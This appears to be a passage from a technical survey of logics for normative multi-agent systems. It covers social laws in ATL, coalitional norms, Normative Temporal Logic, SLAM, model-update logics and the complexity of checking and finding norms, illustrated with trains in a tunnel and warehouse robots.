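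Closing aisle 2 to both robots makes the collision certain, even though the rule treats them equally and each ban looks harmless. To prevent the collision by banning individual actions, the designer must leave a and b with no aisle in common. Reasonableness requires that each robot keep at least one aisle. With two aisles, each robot therefore keeps exactly one, so only one joint action remains and the law is a dictatorship in that state.

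The last row forbids the two harmful combinations and allows the two harmless ones. No norm of the kind defined so far can do this, because it would have to forbid a from taking aisle 1 only when b takes it, and the two robots choose at the same time.

In the first row, the strategic prohibitions ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩○harm and ¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩○harm are both true without any law, but the robots can still collide. If b tosses a fair coin, they collide with probability one half whatever a does. If b always takes aisle 1 and a has noticed, a can collide with it at will. In ATL, an agent can bring about a result only if it has a strategy that guarantees the result against everything the others are able to do, so neither a's luck nor its knowledge of b's habits counts.

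### Whose actions the law removes

The second row of the table is an instance of a general rule. Let γ be a fixed temporal goal that contains no coalition operator, such as ○harm or ◇race. Suppose a norm restricts only the agents in a set C.

- If A includes every agent in C, then A can force γ under the norm only if it could already force γ without it.
- If A includes no agent in C, then A can still force γ under the norm if it could before.

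*A Framework for Coalitional Normative Systems* (Wu, Wang and Xie, 2011) proves both parts for a wider class of norms. In the first case, any lawful strategy for A was also available to A before the norm, and it has the same outcomes as before because the norm does not restrict the agents outside A. A strategy that guarantees γ under the norm therefore also guaranteed γ without it. In the second case, all of A's old strategies remain lawful. The norm can only delete some of their outcomes, so a strategy that guaranteed γ before the norm still does.

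So removing A's own actions never adds to what A can force, while removing other agents' actions can add to it but never reduces it. If A includes some but not all of the restricted agents, its power may grow or shrink. In the table, banning both robots from aisle 2 restricts a, but a gains the power to force harm because the ban also restricts b.

A designer can use the rule to work out whom a norm must restrict. If A can force γ and the designer wants to remove that ability, the norm must forbid at least one member of A from doing something. Alechina and colleagues observe that norms for strategic prohibitions generally restrict the agents in A, and the rule implies that restricting at least one of them is unavoidable. Conversely, if A cannot yet force γ, a norm can give it that ability only by restricting someone outside A. This is why the parking norm for ambulance i applies to everyone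 else.

The rule also resolves the conflict over the speed limit. Suppose a blanket limit makes D unable to force a race, and the city then lifts it for everyone outside D. Reimposing it on the outsiders could not take any power from D, so D must already be unable to force a race with the limit on D alone. Whenever a blanket ban achieves a strategic prohibition on D, the part that binds D is enough. Since no ambulance belongs to D, the ambulances can still force whatever they could force before the narrower ban.

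A sensible law can cause trouble if a designer adopts only part of it. When both trains are waiting, the repaired law in the previous section forbids W to idle, so that W clears the way, and forbids E to move. Without the ban on E, E could force a crash, because it would know that W had to enter the tunnel.

The word "fixed" in the rule matters. Consider the claim that robot a can reach a state in which it can no longer force harm,

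⟨⟨a⟩⟩○¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩○harm.

The formula is false if a has a destructive action in every state. If a norm forbids that action everywhere, the formula can become true, so a appears to gain an ability by losing an action. This happens because the goal, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩○harm, is itself about a's powers, and the norm changes those powers in the state that a reaches.

### What every norm preserves

The earlier observations about universal and existential formulas are extreme cases of the rule. No norm can remove an ability from the empty coalition, since it includes no restricted agents, or add one to the coalition of all agents, since it includes all of them.

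The exact statement also covers formulas with several coalition operators. A *universal* formula consists of propositions and negated propositions, combined with "and", "or" and the temporal operators, where only ⟨⟨⟩⟩ may stand before a temporal operator. *Existential* formulas have the same form with ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ in place of ⟨⟨⟩⟩. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved two results for any reasonable norm β and any state q:

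- If a universal formula is true at q in S, it is true at q in S†β.
- If an existential formula is true at q in S†β, it is true at q in S.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. A norm does not change which propositions are true in a state, and the cases for "and" and "or" are straightforward. Suppose a universal formula ⟨⟨⟩⟩□υ is true at q in S, and the first result holds for the shorter formula υ. Every run from q in S†β is also a run in S, so υ is true in S at each state along it. By the induction hypothesis, υ is also true at each of those states in S†β. Hence ⟨⟨⟩⟩□υ is true at q in S†β, and the arguments for "next" and "until" are the same. The proof of the second result goes from S†β to S, since a run in S†β that satisfies an existential formula is also a run in S.

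Prohibition can therefore establish safety but cannot create possibilities. In the oxygen-tank example, the claim that the robots can reach the patient's room in one step is existential and false, so no ban on either robot will make it true. Galimullin and colleagues make it true by granting robot 2 the action *right*, which a norm cannot do.

An existential claim is about what all the agents could do together, so the second result does not limit guarantees for smaller groups. For example, a norm cannot create a route to the hospital, but it can ensure that an ambulance is able to use an existing one.

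### Forbidding combinations of actions

The last row of the robots' table requires a different kind of law. Wu, Wang and Xie start from the problem that β₁ had with the trains, which is that a norm that forbids an action also removes harmless joint actions that contain it. Their *coalitional normative system* consists of a coalition C and, for each state, a list of joint actions that the members of C must not choose together. In every state, the list must leave C at least one joint action.

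An ordinary norm has the same effect as a coalitional norm on all agents that forbids every joint action containing a forbidden individual action. But some coalitional norms have no equivalent ordinary norm. Wu and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions each, and a different next state for each of the four joint actions. A coalitional norm can delete only the joint action (1, 2), in which the first agent takes action 1 and the second takes action 2. To delete it, an ordinary norm must forbid one of those individual actions, which also deletes another joint action.

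The three remaining joint actions no longer form a game model in the usual sense, where each agent has its own list of actions and every combination is possible. Here the first agent may choose 1 and the second may choose 2, but not at the same time. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the members of C negotiate before they act and never agree on a forbidden combination.

The extra precision depends on this assumption. A driver can obey "keep right" alone, but two robots that must not choose the same aisle have to agree on who goes where. The more agents C includes, the more messages they must exchange, which is one reason to prefer a norm that binds as few agents as possible. In their 2026 paper on the cost of social laws, Wu and colleagues describe restrictions on joint actions as the more flexible way to modify a system, but the laws they synthesise there forbid only individual actions.

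ATL's definition of "can force" no longer fits these models, so the 2011 paper introduces *Coordinated ATL* (Co-ATL). Co-ATL has the same formulas as ATL, and the time needed to check them has the same order of growth, but it changes which strategies and outcomes count. A choice by coalition A is lawful if it is part of at least one permitted joint action. The outcomes of that choice include only those of permitted joint actions that contain it. A's choice can therefore limit what the other agents may do at the same moment.

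This has an odd consequence for the two robots under the ban on (1, 1) and (2, 2). If a chooses aisle 1, the only permitted joint action is (1, 2), so a can force b into aisle 2. But if b chooses aisle 1, the only permitted joint action is (2, 1), so b can force a into aisle 2. In Co-ATL, both of these are true:

- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○(a is in aisle 1 and b is in aisle 2)
- ⟨⟨b⟩⟩○(a is in aisle 2 and b is in aisle 1)

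In ordinary ATL the two statements could not both be true, because the agents could follow their strategies at the same time and the result would have to satisfy both descriptions. In Co-ATL, "a can force φ" means that a gets φ if its choice stands and the others adapt to it. Which robot adapts depends on the negotiation, which the model does not describe. The ban prevents every collision and leaves two joint actions, as intended, but it also lets each robot constrain the other's choice if its own choice stands, which neither could do before. A strategic prohibition therefore rules out more in Co-ATL than in ATL, since it also covers abilities that A would have only by getting its way in the negotiation.

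### The limits of a coalition's normative power

A designer often controls only some of the agents and may want to know what a norm on them could change. To answer this, Wu and colleagues give two classes of formulas for each coalition C. No norm on C can make a false formula in the first class true, or a true formula in the second class false.

| | No norm on C can make it true | No norm on C can make it false |
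|---|---|---|
| Coalitions allowed in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ | A includes all of C | A includes none of C |
| "Not" may precede | a formula that no norm on C can make false | a formula that no norm on C can make true |

Both classes contain all propositions and allow "and", "or" and the temporal operators. Each class is defined in terms of the other because negation exchanges truth and falsity. If no norm can make ψ false, then no norm can make ¬ψ true.

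Take the trains and suppose the designer can restrict only E. The formula ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇crash belongs to the first class, since no restriction on E can give E the power to force a crash. Its negation therefore belongs to the second class, and so does

⟨⟨W⟩⟩□¬⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇crash,

which means that W can keep the system forever in states where E is unable to force a crash. If this is true, no norm on E alone can make it false. The classes thus extend the rule for fixed goals to some goals that mention powers. The earlier example about robot a, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩○harm, belongs to neither class for norms on a, which is why a norm could make it true.

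Wu and colleagues also claim the converse. For every formula outside the first class, there is some model in which a norm on C makes it true, and for every formula outside the second, there is some model in which a norm on C makes it false. To argue for the first part, they consider a coalition A that does not include all of C and look for a model in which A cannot force the goal alone but A and C can force it together. The norm then restricts the members of C to their part in the joint strategy, so A can force the goal alone.

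Read literally, this converse is too strong. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○(p ∧ ¬p) lies outside the first class if A lacks a member of C, but no norm in any model can make it true because its goal is a contradiction. Goals that are always true cause the same problem because the formula is never false. The converse needs an exception for formulas whose truth value cannot vary. The results about what norms on C *cannot* change still hold, and designers use these results to rule out a search in advance.

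The larger the coalition under the norm, the fewer limits there are on what the norm can change. A norm on the empty coalition changes nothing. For norms on all agents, the first class contains the existential formulas and the second contains the universal ones, and both also contain formulas that combine the two types using negation. These limits also apply to ordinary norms, which are a special case of coalitional norms on all agents.

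For strategic prohibitions and permissions, the designer can tell what a norm cannot do from which agents belong to each coalition. Suppose a warehouse operator can restrict only its own robots, and a second company's robots share the floor. A norm on the operator's robots cannot remove the second company's power to force any outcome with its robots. It also cannot give the operator's robots, as a group, any new power, because that would require restricting other agents. It can take powers away from the operator's robots, or give the second company's robots guarantees that they lacked, such as a clear aisle.

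## Logics that name norms and changes of norms

So far the norm has been specified outside the formula, so every ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in a formula is evaluated under the same norm, on the assumption that everyone obeys it. No single formula can state that a train has a guarantee under one norm but not under another, or that the guarantee still holds if the other driver ignores the rules. Logicians have therefore added operators that name a norm and, more recently, operators that change the model.

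Two norms for the trains will serve as examples. *West* is the repaired norm from the tunnel example. Under it, no train may enter an occupied tunnel or idle inside the tunnel. In q₅, the state where both trains are waiting, the westbound train W must enter while the eastbound train E idles. *East* differs only in q₅, where E must enter while W idles.

### Ability within a norm

*On obligations and normative ability* (Wooldridge and van der Hoek, 2005) adds the norm to the coalition operator. In its language, Normative ATL, ⟨⟨β : A⟩⟩φ means that coalition A can bring about φ within the norm β. If β forbids nothing, this is the ordinary ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ.

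The paper's subtitle announces a step towards a logical analysis of the social contract, the idea in political philosophy that people have reason to accept limits on their own conduct if others accept them too. The trains can strike a small bargain of this kind. Let g_E stand for ◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W), "E gets into the tunnel while W is outside", and let g_W be the same with the trains exchanged. At the start, the following formula is true:

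¬⟨⟨E⟩⟩g_E ∧ ¬⟨⟨W⟩⟩g_W ∧ ⟨⟨west : E⟩⟩g_E ∧ ⟨⟨west : W⟩⟩g_W.

Neither train has the guarantee without the norm, and both have it if both obey. "Within the norm" could also mean that only some of the agents obey, and the answer then changes:

| Who obeys *west* | Can E guarantee g_E? | Can W guarantee g_W? |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | no | no |
| only E | no | yes |
| only W | yes | no |
| both | yes | yes |

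Each train's guarantee depends entirely on the other train obeying. A norm that removes some of A's own actions never adds to what A can force, so if A can force a fixed goal when everyone obeys, A can also force it when only the others obey. Each party therefore has a reason to want the others bound by the contract, but no reason of this kind to be bound itself.

Later languages represent compliance explicitly. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) start by observing that some agents in real systems will break the rules. In *Playing with Norms*, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak use a variant of ATL to reason about compliance and the abilities of coalitions together, and distinguish individual from collective norms.

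### Obligation as what happens on every lawful run

A simpler language does without coalitions. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, started from CTL, whose two operators mean "on every run" and "on some run". Their Normative Temporal Logic (NTL) replaces these with operators that carry the name of a norm:

- O_β φ, "φ is obligatory under β", means that φ holds on every run that obeys β.
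- P_β φ, "φ is permitted under β", means that φ holds on some run that obeys β.

As in CTL, φ begins with a temporal operator. If everyone obeys, O_β is the same as ⟨⟨β : A⟩⟩ for the empty coalition, and P_β is the same as ⟨⟨β : A⟩⟩ for the coalition of all agents. The norm 0, which forbids nothing, lets NTL express that something is possible but illegal. For example, P_0 ○crash and O_west ○¬crash are both true in q₅.

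Ågotnes and colleagues give a sound and complete set of axioms for NTL. One valid principle is that whatever is obligatory under a norm β is also obligatory under any norm that forbids at least what β forbids, because every run that obeys the second norm also obeys β.

The words "obligatory" and "permitted" come from deontic logic, the study of reasoning about duties. Its standard system has one operator, O, and Oφ is true if φ holds in every ideal alternative to the actual world. A central axiom of this system is that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. The same principle holds in NTL, where it follows from reasonableness, since at least one run always obeys the norm.

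The two systems treat conflicting obligations differently. In the standard system, Op and O¬p contradict each other. In NTL, O_west ○in_W and O_east ○¬in_W are both true in q₅ without contradiction, because the two laws have opposite requirements.

The standard system and NTL also differ over what counts as an obligation. The standard system makes every logical truth obligatory, which is already odd, and NTL adds everything that the agents cannot avoid. Wrecked trains cannot move, so in the crash state it is "obligatory" under every norm that both remain in the tunnel. NTL also counts a norm's side effects as obligations, so under β₂, the ban on all movement, it is obligatory that E never waits at the entrance. O_β φ is best read as a prediction that φ will happen if everyone complies with β, and whoever wrote β need not have had φ in mind.

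### What critics find missing

NTL cannot express who bears a duty. In q₅ the formula O_west ○in_W is true because W must move, but the same formula would describe a case where another agent had to push W into the tunnel. Normative ATL can express which coalition has an ability, though having an ability is different from having a duty.

A second gap concerns "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which arise because someone has broken another obligation. Pigozzi and van der Torre list reasoning about them among the challenges for deontic logic. NTL can handle some cases. Suppose that in q₅ both drivers break *west*, so that E enters and W idles. This leads to q₇, where *west* requires E to leave the tunnel at once and W to stay out. But the trains can also reach q₇ without a violation, if E enters just as W arrives at the entrance, and a norm that depends only on the current state must treat the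 two cases alike. Distinguishing them requires a norm that depends on past states and actions, or a proposition that records the violation.

Pigozzi and van der Torre also ask how to derive obligations for agents who cannot assume that others comply. O_β does not help here, because it covers only runs on which every agent complies.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2013), in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, give each norm a condition that brings it into force, a deadline that ends it and a sanction for breaking it. They then ask whether agents can reach a goal without incurring more than a given number of sanctions. This question can't be asked about a plain list of forbidden transitions, because such a list doesn't attach sanctions to violations.

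A further confusion arises when the designer implements *West* by deleting actions, because driving into an occupied tunnel is then both forbidden and impossible. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* criticises the general tendency in computational systems to equate permission to do something with the power to do it. In institutions, someone can have the power without the permission. For example, an employee whom the firm has forbidden to sign contracts may still bind the firm by signing one. Some of the formal literature describes such powers with "counts as" rules, under which certain behaviour by certain people counts as an official act. NTL separates the forbidden from the impossible, but it has no such rules.

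### Laws written as formulas

In SLAM, short for "social laws on ATL-style models", Galimullin and Kuijer write the law itself in a logical language. An *atomic law* assigns conditions to pairs of an agent and an action, and the agent may perform the action exactly where the condition is true. An action without a condition is unrestricted. Four conditions are enough to express *west*:

| Action | Where *west* allows it |
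|---|---|
| E moves | waiting_E → away_W |
| E idles | ¬in_E |
| W moves | waiting_W → ¬in_E |
| W idles | ¬in_W ∧ ¬(waiting_E ∧ waiting_W) |

A SLAM law does not apply to an agent if it would forbid every action available to that agent, so the crash state needs no exemption. A wrecked train can only idle, and *west* would forbid that, so *west* does not apply to the train.

These conditions mention only facts, but others can contain ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so what an agent may do can depend on what agents can do. Unlike a norm given as a list of states, a SLAM law cannot distinguish two states that satisfy the same formulas. Galimullin and colleagues point out that the designer can remove this limitation by giving every state its own proposition.

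SLAM has two ways to put a law N into a formula. In ⟨⟨N : A⟩⟩○φ, all agents obey N for the step in question, those outside A included, and φ is then evaluated in the original model. The formula [N]φ changes the model for the whole of φ. The difference matters when operators are nested. At the start of the train example,

⟨⟨west : ∅⟩⟩○⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩◇crash

is true, because *west* governs only the first step and the trains can crash afterwards. But [west]⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩◇crash is false, since *west* remains in force. Checking a SLAM formula is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in P, as it is for ATL.

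### Combining laws

SLAM builds complex laws from simpler ones with four operators. The complement of N allows what N disallows. The sum N₁ + N₂ allows whatever either law allows, and the product N₁ × N₂ allows only what both allow. The composition N₁ ∘ N₂ applies N₁ and then applies N₂ to the resulting model.

*West* and *east* are both effective for O₃, the objective that keeps the trains safe and moving. In q₅ their combinations behave as follows:

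| Law | E may | W may | Can the next step be a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| west | idle | move | no |
| east | move | idle | no |
| west + east | move or idle | move or idle | yes |
| west × east | move or idle | move or idle | yes |
| west ∘ east | idle | move | no |
| complement of west | move | idle | no |

The sum is dangerous because each driver can appeal to the law that lets him go. The product is also dangerous, which is more surprising because a designer might expect two safe laws to be at least as safe together. *West* permits E only *idle* and *east* permits it only *move*, so the two laws have no permitted action in common for E. E therefore gets back all its actions under the rule for laws that forbid everything, and so does W. If the two laws always share at least one permitted action for each agent, the product deletes everything that either law deletes and preserves the safety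 of both.

Composition resolves the conflict by giving priority to the norm applied first. If that is *west*, E can only *idle*, and *east* does not apply because it would forbid this last remaining action. The complement of *west* causes no crash in q₅, where it coincides with *east*, but it causes one when E is waiting and W is in the tunnel, because it then obliges E to enter and W to stay.

The order of composition can matter even without a conflict, because the first law may change whether the second law's conditions are true. For example, suppose a law, *depart*, allows E to move only where ⟨⟨E⟩⟩g_E is true, meaning that E can ensure it gets into the tunnel while W is outside. Without any other law, this condition is false at the start. In west × depart, the condition is evaluated in the original model, so E is never allowed to set out. In west ∘ depart, it is evaluated in the model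 where W already obeys *west*. The condition is true at the start of that model, so E is allowed to go.

### Changing the model as the system runs

SLAM laws can only remove actions. Other languages allow more kinds of change, and some treat the changes as moves in a game. The simplest extension is ATL-D, from Galimullin and colleagues, which can grant actions as well as revoke them. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) presents LAMB, a more general language that can rebuild a model piece by piece. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) builds on an earlier language, obstruction logic, and has players with limited budgets make the changes.

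| Language | What can change | Who changes it | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL-D | which actions an agent has | the designer | P-complete |
| LAMB | where joint actions lead, which facts are true, which states exist | the designer | P-complete |
| Obstruction logic | transitions disappear for one step | a "demon" | in P |
| Strategic Deconstruction Logic | transitions disappear for good | a "demon" | PSPACE-complete |
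| Strategic Construction Logic | new transitions appear for good | an "angel" | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategic Update Logic | transitions appear and disappear | angel and demon together | in EXPSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, and EXPSPACE is the class it can solve with exponential memory. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are not in NP.

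An update in ATL-D grants (+) or revokes (−) an action for a set of agents in every state where a given condition is true. Revocations follow SLAM's rule for agents that would have no action left.

The example of the two robots and the oxygen tank uses both kinds. The direct route from the salon, where the tank starts, to the patient, Bob, is closed until robot 2 can go right. Going left leads to Bob as well, but by way of a balcony too warm for the tank. The following formula is true in the salon:

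[true : right → robot 2]⁺ [¬atBob : left → robot 1]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(atBob R ¬warm).

The operator R, "release", means here that the tank stays out of the warmth up to and including the moment it reaches Bob, or forever if it never does. The grant opens the direct route. The revocation closes the balcony route, because the robots move the tank only when they go the same way, and robot 1 cannot go left until the tank has arrived. The grant and the revocation together make the journey safe, but they do not guarantee that it happens, since robot 2 may still refuse to go right.

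Updates can also appear inside a temporal operator. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□[π]⁻φ means that whenever the designer carries out the revocation π, in any run, φ is then true at that point. A designer can use this form to check whether a late intervention would still work.

In a version with knowledge, granting an action can leak information, since agents know which actions they have. Suppose robot 2 can tell the balcony from the indoor rooms but not the salon from Bob's room. If it gains the action *right* everywhere except in Bob's room, it can tell which room it is in by whether it has the action. Robot 1, which cannot tell the salon from the balcony, still does not know which way to go. The designer solves this by granting the action only in the salon and telling robot 1 where the grant applies. Model checking for the version with knowledge is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, roughly as hard as a polynomial-time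 computation that can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems.

**Redirecting transitions.** In LAMB every state has a name, and an update can send a particular joint action to a different state. Consider two agents who leave state q only if they choose the same action, a or b. Agent 1 cannot keep the system in q, because agent 2 might match its choice. If the designer redirects the joint action (a, a) so that it leads back to q, agent 1 can stay there by choosing a:

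[q –(a, a)→ q]⟨⟨1⟩⟩○q.

LAMB can also express fines, which deletion cannot. To penalise the agents for choosing different actions, the designer copies each state, makes the proposition *fine* true in the copies, and redirects the mismatched joint actions to them. The agents can still choose different actions, but they then reach a state where *fine* is true. Matching actions lead from a copy to the same state as they do from the original.

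Obstruction logic describes a game on a graph between a *traveller*, who moves between states, and a *demon*, who blocks transitions. Each transition has a cost. Before every move, the demon may block transitions with a total cost of at most n, but must leave the traveller at least one transition to take. The blocked transitions reopen after the move. The formula ⟨demonⁿ⟩φ means that the demon has a strategy within this budget that ensures φ whatever the traveller does.

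Catta and colleagues use a computer system as their example. The traveller is a user, the demon is a security engineer, and the user should reach the server but not its administrative module. In Strategic Deconstruction Logic, where removal is permanent, the engineer can ensure this from any state outside the module:

⟨demon²⟩□¬admin.

The engineer removes the two links that lead into the module, one from the login stage and one from the rest of the server. Temporary blocking would also work, because the engineer could close whichever link the user was about to reach.

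Obstruction is close to an ordinary norm when the demon's choice depends only on the traveller's current state. The demon then blocks the same transitions on every visit to that state, so the possible runs are those of a fixed model with these transitions deleted. For a formula with a single demon operator, such a strategy amounts to a norm whose cost in each state is at most n.

Permanent removal gives the demon more power than temporary blocking because the demon can close exits before the traveller reaches them. Suppose the traveller passes through two states on the way to a junction with four exits, each exit costs 1 to close, and the demon has a budget of 1 per step. With permanent removal, the demon can close one of the junction's exits while the traveller is at each of the first two states and a third when the traveller arrives, leaving only the exit it prefers. With temporary blocking,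 it can close only one of the four when the traveller arrives.

This advantage also explains the higher complexity. The algorithm must track which transitions remain as well as the traveller's position, whereas with temporary blocking only the position carries over from one step to the next.

**Adding transitions.** In Strategic Construction Logic, the angel adds transitions on a similar budget. The computer system has an error state that a user cannot leave after typing a wrong password. With a budget of 1, the angel can add a link back to the login stage and so secure

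⟨angel¹⟩□(error → some next state is not an error).

But the angel cannot secure ⟨angel¹⟩○¬error from the error state, because the user may stay there. New transitions give the traveller options but do not force it to take them.

Strategic Update Logic lets the two players cooperate or compete. After the engineer has removed both links to the administrative module, an attacker in the error state may have an angel's help. The formula ⟨demon² | angel¹⟩□¬admin means that an engineer with a budget of 2 can keep the attacker out of the module whatever an angel with a budget of 1 does. It is true because the engineer can cut the link from the login stage to the server, and the angel's budget is then too small to restore a route. If the angel's budget is also 2, the formula is false, because the angel can link the error state to the login stage and, once the attacker reaches the login stage, link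 it directly to the module.

The general problem is harder still because a play can pass through far more graphs. When the demon acts alone, transitions only disappear, so the graph changes at most as many times as it has transitions. When both players act, a transition can vanish and return, so one play may pass through exponentially many graphs before it repeats itself. The EXPSPACE algorithm follows plays of that length. For formulas that use only "next", the players make no more moves than the formula has operators, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

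## How hard it is to check a law and to find one

A computer can quickly check whether a proposed norm achieves an objective, provided the model is small enough to write out in full. Finding such a norm is harder, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Both statements concern norms without memory, which forbid the same actions every time the system returns to a state.

### Checking a law step by step

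To check a law with objective φ, a program deletes the forbidden actions and runs ordinary ATL model checking on ⟨⟨⟩⟩□φ. It computes the set of states in which each subformula is true, from the shortest subformula to the longest. It treats each evaluated subformula as a proposition, so it handles only one coalition operator at a time.

The program checks all strategy formulas using one operation, which Laroussinie and colleagues call *controllable predecessors*, a term from control theory. For a coalition A and a set of states Z, CPre(A, Z) is the set of states in which A has a joint choice that is certain to lead into Z at the next step. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ, the program applies this operation once. For "always" and "eventually", it repeats the operation until nothing changes, as in the earlier calculations for the three train formulas. The set of states shrinks for "always" and grows for "eventually".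 The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) works like "eventually ψ", except that the program adds a state only if φ is true there.

The set can change at most n times in a model with n states, so each loop ends. With suitable bookkeeping, the whole check takes time proportional to m × l, where m is the number of transitions and l is the length of the formula.

Take *west*, the repaired law for the tunnel, which leaves 20 of the model's 33 joint actions. One clause of its objective says that a waiting eastbound train can get into the tunnel safely:

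waiting_E → ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W).

The program first computes where the part after the arrow is true.

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | q₄, q₇ | E is in the tunnel and W is not |
| 1 | q₃ | E enters, and W can get no further than the entrance |
| 2 | q₂, q₆ | W has to leave the tunnel, and E can make sure that the next state is q₃ |
| 3 | q₅ | W has to enter the tunnel, which leads to q₆ |
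| 4 | q₀, q₁ | E moves up to the entrance, which leads to q₃, q₅ or q₆ |

A fifth round adds nothing, because the only state left is the crash. E is not waiting in the crash state, so the clause is true in all nine states. The loop for ⟨⟨⟩⟩□ therefore removes none of them, and *west* passes.

The same calculation shows the flaw in β₃, the version without the repair. W may idle in q₅, so q₅ never joins the set and the clause is false there. The loop for ⟨⟨⟩⟩□ therefore starts without q₅ and immediately removes the initial state, because that state can lead to q₅. A model checker would have caught this mistake in the published example.

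To check the coalitional norms in their 2011 paper, Wu and colleagues change only the predecessor step, restricting it to permitted joint actions. Checking such a norm is P-complete.

### When "polynomial" is misleading

The bound m × l depends on the number of transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the fifty robots in Moses and Tennenholtz's warehouse have two actions each, a single state has 2⁵⁰ joint actions, more than a quadrillion. Even an algorithm that reads each entry in a table of these transitions only once would take too long to be useful.

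Engineers avoid the table by describing transitions with rules. Suppose the fifty robots share a lift that breaks only if they all enter at once. Two rules are enough. If every robot enters, the next state is "broken", and otherwise it is "working". Laroussinie and colleagues study models of this kind, in which each state has an ordered list of conditions on the agents' actions, and the first true condition determines the next state.

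Checking takes more work when the description is short. To decide whether a state belongs to CPre(A, Z), the program must now find a choice for A such that, *for every* choice by the other agents, the rules lead into Z. Even if a choice for A is given, confirming that it works means ruling out exponentially many replies. Problems with this "there is … such that for every …" pattern form the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains NP and, by the standard conjectures, is larger. Checking a whole formula may require many such steps, which places the problem in Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with repeated calls to a solver for Σ₂ᴾ problems.

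Laroussinie and colleagues also analysed the first models for ATL, in which an agent's action is a set of states and the system moves to the one state that all the chosen sets share. Their results show how much the description matters:

| How the model describes transitions | Computing one predecessor step | Checking an ATL formula |
|---|---|---|
| a full table | in P | P-complete |
| each action as a set of states | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
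| an ordered list of rules | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |

An earlier analysis wrongly placed the last problem in Σ₂ᴾ. Laroussinie and colleagues traced the error to interpreting the negation ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ to mean that the other agents can prevent φ. The earlier result holds only for formulas without negation, so it does not cover strategic prohibitions.

Rules shorten the list of transitions, but the list of states can be just as long. Thirty yes-or-no variables can describe more than a billion states. For Normative Temporal Logic, which names norms inside formulas, Ågotnes and colleagues therefore developed a symbolic language that describes both models and norms compactly. The complexity of model checking ranges from P-complete, when the model lists its states explicitly and the checker is given what each norm in the formula forbids, to EXPTIME-hard, when the model is symbolic and the checker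 must also determine whether suitable norms exist. In the EXPTIME-hard case, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the size of the description, even if P = NP.

The results about searching for norms assume a full table, so "polynomial" there also means polynomial in the size of that table, which may be too large to write down.

### Counting the candidates

In each of the eight states without a crash, each train can move or idle. A reasonable norm can allow the train only to move, only to idle, or to do either. Wrecked trains can only idle, and the norm has to let them. This gives three choices for each of two trains in each of eight states, so the number of reasonable norms is

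3¹⁶ = 43,046,721.

Many of these norms prevent the crash. In each of q₅, q₆ and q₇, only one joint action leads to it, and five of the nine combinations of choices rule that joint action out. In the other five states, all nine combinations are safe. So 5³ × 9⁵ = 7,381,125 norms, more than one in six, make a crash impossible from every crash-free state. Others are effective because they keep the trains away from the dangerous states.

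A computer can try all 43 million norms on a model this small. But a model with a hundred states and ten agents, each with two actions, has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ reasonable norms, a number with 478 digits.

Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that feasibility is NP-complete when the objective can be any ATL formula. One half of the proof is a guess-and-check argument. A norm is a list of forbidden actions no longer than the model's own list of actions, so the method used for *west* can confirm a correct guess in polynomial time. No similarly fast check is known for confirming that no suitable norm exists, because that is a claim about every norm.

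Finding a norm is not much harder than deciding whether one exists. A program that can decide whether a model has an effective norm can find one by going through the model's actions one by one. It deletes each action and checks whether the reduced model still has an effective norm. If not, it puts the action back. It skips any deletion that would leave an agent without an action. For the trains, this takes at most 32 checks, one for each combination of two trains, two actions and eight states.

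The model that remains at the end satisfies the objective without further prohibitions, because the program would have accepted any necessary prohibition earlier and made it permanent. The method's drawback is that it forbids as much as it can. For coalitional norms, Wu and colleagues showed that feasibility is again NP-complete and that synthesis is complete for FNP, the class of search problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

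### Why the search is hard

The other half of the proof shows that a fast method for deciding feasibility would also give a fast way to decide whether a directed graph has a *Hamiltonian cycle*. Such a cycle follows the arrows, visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether one exists is a classic NP-complete problem, and nobody has found a fast method for it.

Any graph in which every vertex has an outgoing arrow can serve as a game model with one agent. The vertices are the states, the arrows leaving a vertex are the agent's actions there, and each vertex v has a proposition that is true only at v. The objective is that the agent eventually visits every vertex, whatever it does within the law:

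⋀ᵥ ⟨⟨⟩⟩◇v.

For example, suppose an agent starts at a in a graph with three vertices a, b and c and the arrows a→b, a→c, b→a, b→c and c→a. There are three options for a reasonable norm at a, three at b and one at c, so there are nine reasonable norms.

If the norm permits a→c, the agent can go back and forth between a and c forever and never visit b. An effective norm must therefore forbid a→c, so that the agent goes from a to b. It must also forbid b→a, because otherwise the agent could go back and forth between a and b forever and never visit c. That leaves only the Hamiltonian cycle a→b→c→a, so exactly one of the nine norms is effective.

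The argument works for every graph, so a reasonable and effective norm exists exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Under a reasonable norm the agent can always continue, and since the graph is finite, the agent can reach a cycle that repeats no vertex and go round it forever. If the norm is also effective, that cycle must contain every vertex, which makes it Hamiltonian. Conversely, if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the norm that forbids every arrow outside the cycle is reasonable and effective.

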